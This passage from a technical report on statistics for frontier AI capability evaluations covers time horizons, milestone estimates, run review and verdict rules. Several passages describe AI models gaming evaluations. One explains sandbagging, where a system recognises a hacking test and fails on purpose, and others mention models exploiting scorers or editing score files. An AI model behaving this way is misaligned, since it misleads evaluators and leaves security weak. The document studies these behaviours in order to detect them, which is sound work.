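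As a demonstration, METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Extending the fitted curves to a 128-hour task gives a success probability of about 20% for the real record and about 8% for the altered one. A claim that the model has passed a 10% success threshold at that length could therefore depend on a few careless mistakes on ten-minute tasks.

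The curve's symmetry is also a problem because it forces the 20% horizon to be as far above the 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale, as the 80% horizon is below it. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 20% horizon comes out at about 123 hours, four times as long as the longest task in the suite. METR acknowledges that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, since two parameters cannot fit both ends of the curve separately. It says there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

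Its March analysis included about ten other ways of fitting the data. One capped the success probability at 99.5%, so that failures on trivial tasks had less effect on the fit. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared error instead of maximising the log-likelihood, or used flexible curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

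METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it implies a horizon of a little over eight hours for Opus 4.6. This is a good reason to prefer a shared slope in general, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest level because the comparison averages over the whole suite, in which most tasks are short.

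A mistake in METR's software had a smaller effect. Until March 2026, the software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Errors in the human times

The curve also depends on the human time for each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true time, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Each level of METR's protocol covers a factor of four, so about one in five of the researchers' estimates is off by more than the width of a level.

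These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded times. A disproportionate number of those times are too long, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to end up in this group. A model that solves the overestimated tasks gets credit for harder work than it has done.

METR checked the size of this effect in two ways. When it capped the human times at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. It also used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds extra noise to the human times, refits the curve, and measures how the horizon changes as the noise grows. Extending that trend back to zero noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the same correction, three other curve types gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so some of the disagreement between curves may have come from noise in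 the times.

The correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%, and METR could not rule out any true reduction from 0% to 60%.

An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The reanalysis also found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

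METR's noise correction and ErnestScribbler's correction for failures are similar in size but opposite in sign, so the published horizons could have been either too long or too short.

### Letting difficulty depart from human time

METR's curve treats human time as the measure of difficulty, so two tasks that each take a person four hours count as equally hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. They apply it to 26 AI models and METR's 228 tasks. A model with ability α has this chance of solving a task with difficulty θ:

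ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

The difficulty θ is the sum of a function f of the task's human time, an adjustment for the task's family, and an adjustment for the task itself. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which never falls as human time increases. All 26 models share the same f. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve its predictions.

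The extra flexibility helps when a task's recorded human time is wrong. If models that usually fail 16-hour tasks keep solving one of them, its estimated difficulty falls even though its recorded time stays the same. But at the hardest level, earlier models may have failed every task. Those failures show only that the tasks are hard, so the estimate of how hard they are must again rely on human time.

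A model's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. The attempts were all successes or all failures in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and had the success rates from METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian's method therefore also includes a correlation between attempts, which reduces the influence of tasks that a model attempted many times.

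They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Where tasks of different lengths are about equally hard, a slight change in the success rate can also change the estimated horizon a lot. This may explain why METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when the suite changed, below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

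On task families held out of the fitting, the new method scored better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so a better statistical method does little for an evaluator interested in the hardest tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore be better for ranking models on this suite than for estimating how many hours of work the models can do.

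### Pooling results across models

A hierarchical Bayesian analysis extends the same idea to any test with groups of related results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for this from the AI Security Institute, intended in part for tests with fewer than 20 results. The evaluator specifies how attempts are grouped into tasks, how tasks are grouped into subject areas, and which models attempted the same tasks. The software then estimates all the success rates at once and gives each an interval.

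The gain in precision comes from partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, and moves it further when the group has few results. It is a compromise between estimating each group only from its own results (no pooling) and giving every group the same estimate (complete pooling). The size of the shift also depends on how much the groups differ, which the software estimates from the data. In effect, the other groups' results provide a prior, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one.

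At the hardest level, the choice of groups to pool matters a great deal. Suppose earlier models' success rates on the top rung vary around 10%, in a pattern close to the sceptical Beta(1, 9) prior from the discussion of intervals, and a new model solves three of the five tasks:

| Prior for the new model | Estimated success probability | Probability that it is 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ignoring earlier models | 57% | 98% |
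| Beta(1, 9), from earlier models | 27% | 70% |

The pooled estimate is better if the new model resembles the earlier ones, since three successes probably included some luck. But if the model is the first of a new kind, pooling hides most of the evidence for a dangerous jump in capability. The test exists to detect such jumps, so an evaluator should report the unpooled result next to the pooled one. Including the new model's results on easier levels in the analysis also helps. If the model beats its predecessors on all those levels, its expected success rate at the hardest level is higher, and pooling lowers its estimate less.

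Luettgau and colleagues argue for reporting probabilities, using the example of a threshold of 25% correct answers. It would be unreasonable to call a model entirely harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, so a single score is a poor basis for a verdict near the threshold. The problem is worse with five tasks, where one extra success moves the score by 20 percentage points.

Their rule for equivalence is less safe with small samples. Under this rule, complete overlap between two models' intervals counts as evidence that the models are equally capable. Two models that each fail all five tasks have identical intervals, but one could have a true success rate of 1% and the other 30%.

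### Whether the pattern continues at the top

METR's logistic curve, Nguyen and Fithian's spline and a hierarchical analysis that pools across levels all assume that the pattern at the lower levels continues at the top. Nguyen and Fithian say there is no reason in principle why the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should stay nearly straight for longer tasks, and that it could again become unusually flat or steep.

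The relationship between task length and difficulty for models has already changed slope once. A straight line fitted only to results on tasks under 2 minutes would have overestimated how hard 30-minute tasks were for models, an error that leads evaluators to miss that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A line fitted only to results on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would have underestimated how hard tasks of several hours were.

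Five tasks are too few to reliably reveal such a bend. In the example with 125 tasks, the curve gives a 16% success probability on level 6. If the true probability were zero, the model would fail all five tasks, but a model with a 16% success probability would also do that 42% of the time, so the failures would not be significant evidence against the curve. If the true probability were 50%, the model would need at least three successes to reject the curve at the usual 5% level, and it would get that many only half the time.

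An evaluator can test the method on older models. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the evaluator can fit the curve to tasks under an hour and compare its predictions with the model's actual results on four-hour tasks, which are more plentiful than the longest ones. If the curve repeatedly fails this check, evaluators should not trust it at the hardest level. Passing gives some support for using the curve there, but the hardest tasks may still differ from the rest in more than length.

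The hardest tasks probably require skills that easier ones don't test. METR points out that most projects that take people months require collaboration, and that none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person. Choosing a research direction also takes judgement, which short coding tasks hardly require. The November update includes some tasks that do require it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A curve fitted to automatically scored tasks would not have predicted either result.

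Human completion time can also be a poor predictor of difficulty for AI outside software. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically valuable tasks. If the relationship is weak in a new domain, results on easier levels add little to the estimate for the hardest level, so an evaluator should check the relationship before fitting any curve.

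In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR-style horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives from a broader index of benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison requires converting one index to another, so METR's own measurements don't account for all of the gap. The gap is still a serious reason not to read a horizon of a working week as the ability to do a colleague's job for a week. It is less informative about whether a model could pass five more self-contained tasks, which is the narrower question the curve can help answer.

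### What METR's intervals can settle

METR agrees with its critics that people read too much into individual time-horizon estimates. Its range for Opus 4.5 ran from almost two hours to more than twenty, and in its January 2026 note on limitations METR insisted that "we mean those error bars". The note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR also reports in its March analysis that most of the alternative methods keep the estimate inside the published interval, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. These findings reasonably support the width of the intervals but not the point estimates, because the alternatives METR tried mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons. Errors in the same direction make an estimate biased as well as imprecise.

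Differences between models are usually more reliable than absolute values. If a task's recorded time is twice as long as it should be, the error raises the horizon of every model that can solve the task, so much of it cancels when models are compared. Trends are usually more reliable too. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even when the horizons themselves changed a great deal.

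The errors cancel only partly when models are compared. METR says the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller", and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Changing the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The RE-Bench tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon far more than those of most other models, so they exaggerated its lead as well as its absolute score.

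METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so a reader can't work out the uncertainty in the difference between two models from their published intervals. An evaluator with the raw results can draw the same families and tasks for both models in every resample, refit both curves, and record the ratio of the newer model's horizon to the older model's. If the ratio is above 1 in at least 97.5% of the resamples, the newer model is better on tasks of this kind, even if neither horizon is known to within a factor of three.

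## Using partial progress on tasks that models rarely finish

An evaluator who doubts that results on easier tasks carry over to the hardest level can examine the failed attempts on the hardest tasks. Most long tasks have intermediate steps, or milestones, that the evaluator can score separately. Each attempt's score is then the number of milestones it completed.

Completion counts can hide large differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of attempts at the company's "Hard" hacking challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite", so the counts there can't show which came closer.

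### What an average of 22 steps leaves out

The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0 of 10, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Scoring each attempt by the number of steps completed can distinguish two models with fewer attempts than counting full completions, as long as each model's scores don't vary too much.

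The averages don't show how much individual attempts vary. Mythos Preview's three completed attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the six-step lead therefore comes from the three completions. Ten attempts could average exactly 22 steps with anywhere from zero to six completions.

The institute's chart also shows a band from the lowest to the highest attempt at each token budget. The band doesn't show where most attempts stopped, and its width depends on the number of attempts. Three older models made 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst of 5 attempts is about a third smaller than for 15, so the band could narrow at 10 million tokens even if the model was no more consistent. Publishing the last step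 each attempt reached would be more useful.

### Multiplying the steps

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned milestones into an estimate of the success probability in a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give the formula for a task with k milestones, M₁ to M_k:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_k−1)

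Each factor after the first is the chance of passing a milestone given that the model has passed the one before. To estimate it, the evaluator starts the model as if it had already done the earlier work, has it attempt the next milestone several times, and records the success rate. The earlier work can be a human-written "golden" solution, which DeepMind used, or the record of one of the model's own successful attempts.

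Take a made-up task with five steps, each with a success probability of 0.8. The chance of completing the task is 0.8^5, or 33%.

The method saves money when few full attempts would reach the later steps. The table compares ten attempts at each of the five steps with as many full attempts as the same money would buy, assuming that every step costs the same and that a full attempt ends at its first failure.

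| Success probability of each step | Whole task | Standard error, step by step | Standard error, full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 12 points | 12 points (15 attempts) |
| 0.4 | 1% | 1.0 points | 1.8 points (30 attempts) |

With a success probability of 0.8 at each step, the evaluator gains almost nothing from the milestones. At 0.4, there is a 73% chance that all thirty full attempts fail, while the step-by-step estimate would rarely be zero. Højmark and colleagues prove that an estimate from N attempts at every milestone never has a larger variance than one from N full attempts. However, that comparison does not account for the extra steps the milestone method has to run, since many full attempts end before the later steps.

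### How errors in the steps combine

Suppose the model passes each of the five steps in 8 of 10 attempts. Each step's estimated success rate then has a standard error of about 16% of its value. The relative error for the product of the five rates is √5 times as large, or about 35%. An approximate 95% interval for the whole task runs from 16% to 66%, so it doesn't settle whether the model's success rate has crossed 20%. Multiplying the limits of the five exact intervals would give 2% to 88%, which is too wide because it assumes that all five estimates are wrong in the same direction.

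The priors on milestones multiply too. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, note that DeepMind gave each milestone an independent uniform prior. For a five-step task, these priors imply only a 2% chance, before any attempts, that the success probability is 20% or more, compared with 80% under a single uniform prior on the whole task. After 8 successes in 10 at every step, they also lower the estimate for the task from 33% to 24%. An evaluator could therefore make a model look safer just by dividing the task into more milestones.

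Dependence between steps can make the product too high or too low. Suppose that in half of its attempts the model starts with a good plan and passes all five steps, and in the other half it has a 60% chance at each step. If the evaluator tests each step with a fresh start, the average success rate per step is 80% and the product is again 33%. But a full attempt keeps the same plan throughout, so the true rate of finishing the task is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^5, or 54%.

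A golden solution can cause the opposite error because the model doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code, but fail when they have to sequence those tasks or fix their own errors. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single challenges at least once and averaged 59% on its multi-step scenarios. Those figures fit the pattern, but solving a challenge at least once is also an easier standard than an average success rate.

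Starting each step from the model's own successful attempts reduces both biases, because the model continues with its earlier plans and mistakes. However, if only two or three attempts passed the previous milestone, all later attempts start from those same few and are no longer independent.

### Turning an expert's help into a probability

If a model couldn't get past a milestone, DeepMind used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model produces N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one likely to make progress, and the model continues from there.

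The position of the expert's choice measures how much help the model received. Choosing the continuation in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so the first costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. To estimate the chance of unaided success, the evaluator multiplies the corresponding probabilities:

P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

If the expert picks the first continuation at four steps and the second at one, the estimate is (1/2)^4 × 1/6, or about 1%.

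The formula never gives a step more than a 50% chance of success, even if almost any continuation would work. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate without making the task noticeably harder. An easy task with enough trivial steps would therefore get the same score as a hard one, so no formula can convert these scores into reliable success rates. Expert help can still uncover behaviour that a model would rarely show unaided.

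### The estimates against observed success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten short tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. They made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, starting from the model's own successes. They gave the full attempts a strict score, which required the correct answer at every milestone in order, and a second score based only on the final answer.

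| Task (milestones) | Milestone estimate | Observed, strict | Observed, final answer only | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script (2) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 67% | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders (5) | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume (2) | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% | 3% |

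Under strict scoring, the milestone estimates were good, and the observed rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and seven of the observed rates were outside the interval. Two of those seven were less than two percentage points above the interval's upper limit, which is within the sampling error for 100 attempts. However, the rate for freon volume was 26 points above the limit, and the rate for the scavenger hunt was 31 points above it. Models often reached the right answer without passing the milestones in the expected order, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks.

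The expert estimates were far too low and had little relation to the observed rates. For repeated doubling, the estimate of 0.4% equals (1/2)^8, the probability for eight first choices at 1/2 each. The estimates came from only three guided attempts per task, and the average excluded failed attempts. Excluding them raised the estimates, so it can't explain why they were so low.

Only one of the ten tasks had an observed success rate below 20%, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate the milestone method is when completions are rare. The direction of the error is still a concern, because an underestimate can support a false ceiling claim.

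### What forty failures at four milestones can show

Multiplying milestone probabilities has the largest effect when a model fails every attempt. On a four-milestone DeepMind task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that DeepMind's 97.5% upper bound on the chance of completing the task was below 1 in 2,700. Getting a 97.5% bound that low from full attempts would take about 10,000 failures in a row.

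Forty short attempts can replace 10,000 full ones only if the steps are independent enough for their success probabilities to be multiplied. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden factor determines whether the model succeeds at every step. If that factor is present in a share r of attempts, the chance of completing the task is r, however many steps it has. Forty failures would then support an upper bound of only about 9% on that chance.

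They also use the forty failures to calculate how many tries an agent could have before its chance of completing the task rose above 1%, where a try is one attempt at a single milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, a simple formula gives 169 tries and a computer-assisted proof gives 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is only 10. An attacker inside a network can often keep that access after a later step fails, so the lower figure seems safer for hacking tasks.

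Both figures depend on two assumptions that the test doesn't check. The first is that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. The second is that its chance of completing each step is never higher in real use than it was from the prepared starting point.

### Milestones that allow for other routes

Some recent benchmarks are designed to give credit for unexpected routes. *DataClawBench* (2026), a set of financial data tasks, uses a language model to judge whether an agent obtained the right intermediate values, whatever method it used. If the agent reaches a later milestone, the judge can also credit it with the earlier ones that the result depends on. When the final answer is wrong, the judge looks for the first missed milestone. These rules should reduce the underestimate that Højmark and colleagues found, although the judge can make mistakes.

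Even flexible rules need a list of milestones, which is hard to write for a task with no planned solution. The AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy range without deliberately planting a way in, and the models that solved it found unplanned attack paths. Scoring against a list based on an expected path could have counted some of that work as no progress.

Other methods use a score instead of fixed routes. Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method to subset simulation, an engineering technique for estimating rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this technique to language models. The method samples prompts, scores the severity of the resulting behaviour, and raises the threshold in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each stage, four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Any result above the highest threshold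 is also above the lower ones, so no route can skip a stage. An agent's progress through a network can rarely be scored this way, because an attempt can look unpromising until it suddenly succeeds.

Step-by-step estimates work best when the steps are nearly identical. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a random sample of moves to estimate a model's success rate per step on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The starting position and correct move are known for every step, and the error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. On a cyber range, by contrast, the success rate for scouting a network is a poor predictor of the success rate for taking it over.

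### When partial progress can support a claim

The product of the step success rates is useful for a crossing claim if the evaluator starts each step from the model's own work and the lower limit of the interval is above the threshold. Unexpected routes would only raise the true success rate. A few full attempts are still a good check. If a product of 33% is correct, ten full attempts will all fail only 2% of the time. The claim also covers only that task, because 32 scored steps on one range are all part of a single task.

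Partial progress adds less to a ceiling claim than it seems to. If none of 14 full attempts gets past the third milestone, the evaluator can put the success probability below 20%, but the 14 failures to finish would support the same bound even if the evaluator had recorded no milestones.

Starting the model at a single difficult step can take less compute than running the whole task. Suppose every route to completing the task includes that step, and the evaluator gives the model a starting point and budget at least as good as it would have there in a full attempt. If the model then fails the step in all 14 attempts, its success probability on the whole task is below 20% with 95% confidence, whatever its chances at the other steps. This bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, but the evaluator has to defend the claim that no other route exists.

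The average number of steps completed isn't enough to support either claim. In the five-step example, a model with an 80% chance of passing each step completes 54% of the steps on average and finishes the task a third of the time. A model that always passes the first four steps and never passes the fifth completes 80% of the steps but never finishes the task.

The average is most misleading when no attempt has tested the last step. If a model has an 80% chance of completing each of the first four steps and an unknown chance of completing the fifth, its chance of completing the task could be anywhere from zero to 41%. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint's attempts on Cooling Tower did not test the industrial steps. A few attempts that began just past the IT part would have tested them directly.

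## Checking the runs and reporting a verdict

A count of completions or milestones is reliable only if the attempts behind it are valid. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in how each attempt went, but not for a task that nobody could solve, a scorer that passes wrong answers, or a model that was holding back. A few such faults hardly change the score in a test with hundreds of tasks, but a single one can change the verdict at the hardest level, with only a few tasks.

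### One faulty task in five

When five tasks count equally, each is worth 20 percentage points. If a missing file makes one task impossible, no model can score above 80%, and if a broken scorer passes every attempt at a task, every model scores at least 20%. Either fault in one of fifty tasks would move the score by at most two points.

A faulty task also changes the error rates. With one attempt at each of five tasks and an alarm at two successes, a model with a true success rate of 10% sets off a false alarm 8% of the time. If the scorer for one task passes every attempt, the false alarm rate rises to 34%, because one real success on the other four tasks is then enough. If one task is impossible, the power to detect a model with a 40% success rate falls from 66% to 52%. With twenty tasks and an alarm at five successes, one scorer that passes every attempt raises the false alarm rate from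 4% to only 11%.

| Fault | Effect on the success rate | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task impossible or ambiguous | Too low | Read the failed runs, and have a person complete the task |
| Scorer rejects correct work | Too low | Read the failed runs |
| Solution leaked into training data | Too high | Change the task's details and test again |
| Model exploits the scorer | Too high | Read the successful runs |
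| Budget ends the run early | Too low for a larger budget | Count the runs that hit the limit, and repeat some with more |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Ask another team to improve the set-up |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Fine-tune on worked solutions, and look for odd failures on easy tasks |

Most of these faults hide capability, so they are especially dangerous for ceiling claims. But a single false success can also badly distort the verdict. In their theoretical model, Bova and colleagues take the highest detected level as the verdict and assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. If the system can exploit the scorer, this assumption no longer holds, and one false success at the top level determines the verdict.

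Simple algebra shows how scoring errors affect a small test. Suppose the true success probability is p, the scorer wrongly passes a share f of failed attempts, and it wrongly fails a share m of successful ones. Then:

recorded success rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

When p is close to zero, nearly all recorded successes are false positives, which occur at rate f. If f is 5%, a model that never succeeds still has a 51% chance of at least one recorded success in 14 attempts. A single false positive would ruin the plan to support a 20% ceiling with 14 straight failures.

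Successes that the scorer misses weaken the claim that the true success rate is below the ceiling, even when every recorded result is a failure. Fourteen failures put the recorded success rate below 19%. If the scorer misses a fifth of the real successes, the true rate could be as high as 24%, which is above the ceiling.

An evaluator can make a similar allowance for weak elicitation. METR's protocol tells developers to adjust the measured score for further elicitation and scaling before they compare it with a threshold. If better tools might double the success rate, the evaluator needs to show a measured rate below 10% to keep the rate with those tools below 20%. That takes 29 failures in a row instead of 14. Choosing the multiplier is the hard part. Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate about fourteenfold, and allowing for a gain that large would take more than 200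 failures in a row.

No multiplier can correct for deliberate underperformance. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a hacking test and fails on purpose, so that its developer leaves security too weak. Fine-tuning may bring out the hidden ability, but they point out that it needs training examples from people, who cannot write examples of attacks nobody has discovered. Worked solutions may also be scarce at the hardest level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Any evaluator who makes a ceiling claim should report what they did to check for deliberate underperformance.

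### How METR reviews its runs

METR does most of its checking before anyone calculates a time horizon. Its procedure has six steps:

1. Get access to the model, learn how it behaves, and fix problems with the connection. For an open model, find a provider that runs it correctly.
2. Improve the set-up on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold, and remove failures that have nothing to do with ability.
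3. Launch six runs at each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time.
4. Repair broken tasks and infrastructure, and restart the affected runs.
5. Check whether the model had enough tokens, and flag runs that may have exploited the scoring. Language models and keyword searches flag some of these runs, and people flag others.
6. Have several people review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores before the analysis.

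METR's protocol adds two checks that are well suited to a small test. The evaluator reads every run that scored below the maximum and works out why, to rule out problems with the task, scorer, infrastructure or scaffold. The evaluator also checks that the results make sense. Success rates should be higher on easier tasks and approach 100% on the easiest, and a few tasks shouldn't account for most of the score. A model that fails simple tasks but solves hard ones may have hit a bug or may be underperforming on purpose.

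Both successes and failures need review, because checking only successes for cheating can only lower the score and checking only failures for bugs can only raise it. METR needs automatic flags because it has about a thousand runs. The hardest level may have only thirty, so people can read them all. Ideally, the reviewers would judge each run without knowing how close the total was to the threshold.

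A separate development set is harder to arrange with only five tasks. If the evaluator tunes the scaffold on the tasks that decide the verdict, the score will probably overstate performance on other tasks of that kind. A scaffold tuned on easier tasks may not suit month-long work, but easier tasks still seem the better choice for a crossing claim. If a ceiling claim depends on the tuning, the evaluator can build one or two extra hard tasks for it.

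Reviewers also need a rule for whether a task solved through an unintended shortcut counts as solved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges as solved, including two where the model found such a shortcut. Experts read those two transcripts and judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google DeepMind counted them to be cautious.

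Using the higher count, 11 of 12, is sensible when the main worry is missing a dangerous capability. For a claim that the model has crossed a capability threshold, the cautious count is the lower one, 9 of 12. The exact 95% interval is 62% to 100% for 11 of 12 and 43% to 95% for 9 of 12, so an evaluator should report both counts and check whether the verdict changes.

A shortcut can also be a real success. A model that breaks into a network by a route the network's designers overlooked has done what an attacker would do, unlike a model that edits the file containing its score. Reviewers can ask whether the same action would work against a real target.

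### Tasks that looked hardest because of bad luck

Some evaluators define the hardest level as the tasks that earlier models failed. Those models will have failed a few of the tasks by chance, and these will look easier on a second test even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large pool of tasks. If the evaluator runs each task once and keeps only those the model failed, their average success probability is 1/3, so the model should score about 33% on a retest after scoring 0% the first time. If the evaluator keeps only tasks the model failed in all n runs, the expected success rate on a retest is 1/(n + 2), which is 14% after five failures and about 4% after 25.

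In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate copies of websites. They ran the same simple agent with five different language models and called a task hard only if every run failed. After one run with each model, 188 tasks counted as hard. After five runs with each, 158 did, a drop of 16%. The number of easy tasks, which all the models solved every time, fell from 38 to 14.

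The count of hard tasks was still falling at the fifth run, so Zambrano and colleagues describe the 158 tasks as hard only for these models and this number of runs. Using only one of the models, with five runs, would have left between 213 and 268 hard tasks, depending on the model.

They then gave agents a written plan for each of the 158 tasks, in several formats and with several pairs of models. For 45 of the tasks, at least one set-up succeeded, and they credit planning with all of these successes. But the set-ups together made 195 attempts at each task. If an agent without a plan could solve a task 1% of the time, the task would have a 78% chance of going unsolved in all 25 sorting runs, and then an 86% chance of being solved at least once in 195 more attempts at the same success rate.

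Luck probably explains only part of the gain. A set-up that solved a task by a rare fluke would usually do so in only one of its five runs, or 20%. On the tasks that each set-up solved at least once, average success rates ranged from 30% to 85%. Rerunning the agent without a plan on the same 158 tasks would have shown how much of the gain came from planning.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to measure performance. To measure how much a new model improves on an old one, they also need fresh runs of the old model on the hardest tasks. Comparing the new model's results with the old failures used to classify those tasks as hardest would make even an identical model look better.

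Choosing the hardest tasks by which ones models fail also selects broken tasks. Suppose 3 of 100 tasks are impossible because of faults. If the best model has yet to solve 12 tasks, a quarter of those are faulty, and once a later model leaves only six unsolved, half are. Many of WebArena's hard tasks come from its shopping and GitLab sites, which Zambrano and colleagues attribute partly to internal problems with those sites. An evaluator should therefore have proof that someone can complete a task before counting it among the hardest.

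### Three possible verdicts

If the results are clean, the evaluator can turn the count into a verdict. A rule with only two outcomes forces the evaluator to label every unclear result "crossed" or "not crossed". A third outcome, "undecided", keeps the evidence separate from the decision about what to do.

Suppose an evaluator draws ten tasks at random from a class, makes one attempt at each, and sets the threshold at a 30% success probability. Before the test, the evaluator fixes these rules, using exact one-sided 95% bounds:

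- **Crossed:** the lower bound is at or above 30%.
- **Not crossed:** the upper bound is below 30%, and the checks on failed runs and elicitation found no serious fault.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

A model's true rate can only be on one side of the threshold, so the chance of wrongly reporting "crossed" or "not crossed" is at most 5%, whatever that rate is.

| Successes in 10 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict at 30% | Verdict at 20% |
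|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% | Not crossed | Undecided |
| 3 | 9% | 61% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 6 | 30.4% | 85% | Crossed | Crossed |

With a 20% threshold, this test can never return "not crossed", because that verdict needs at least 14 results. The developer should know this before paying for the test. Six successes put the lower bound just above the 30% threshold. If reviewers disallow one of them, the lower bound falls to 22% and the verdict becomes undecided. This is a good reason to settle the rules for reviewing runs in advance too.

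Most tests of this size will end undecided unless the model is far from the threshold:

| True success probability | Not crossed | Undecided | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% | 38% |
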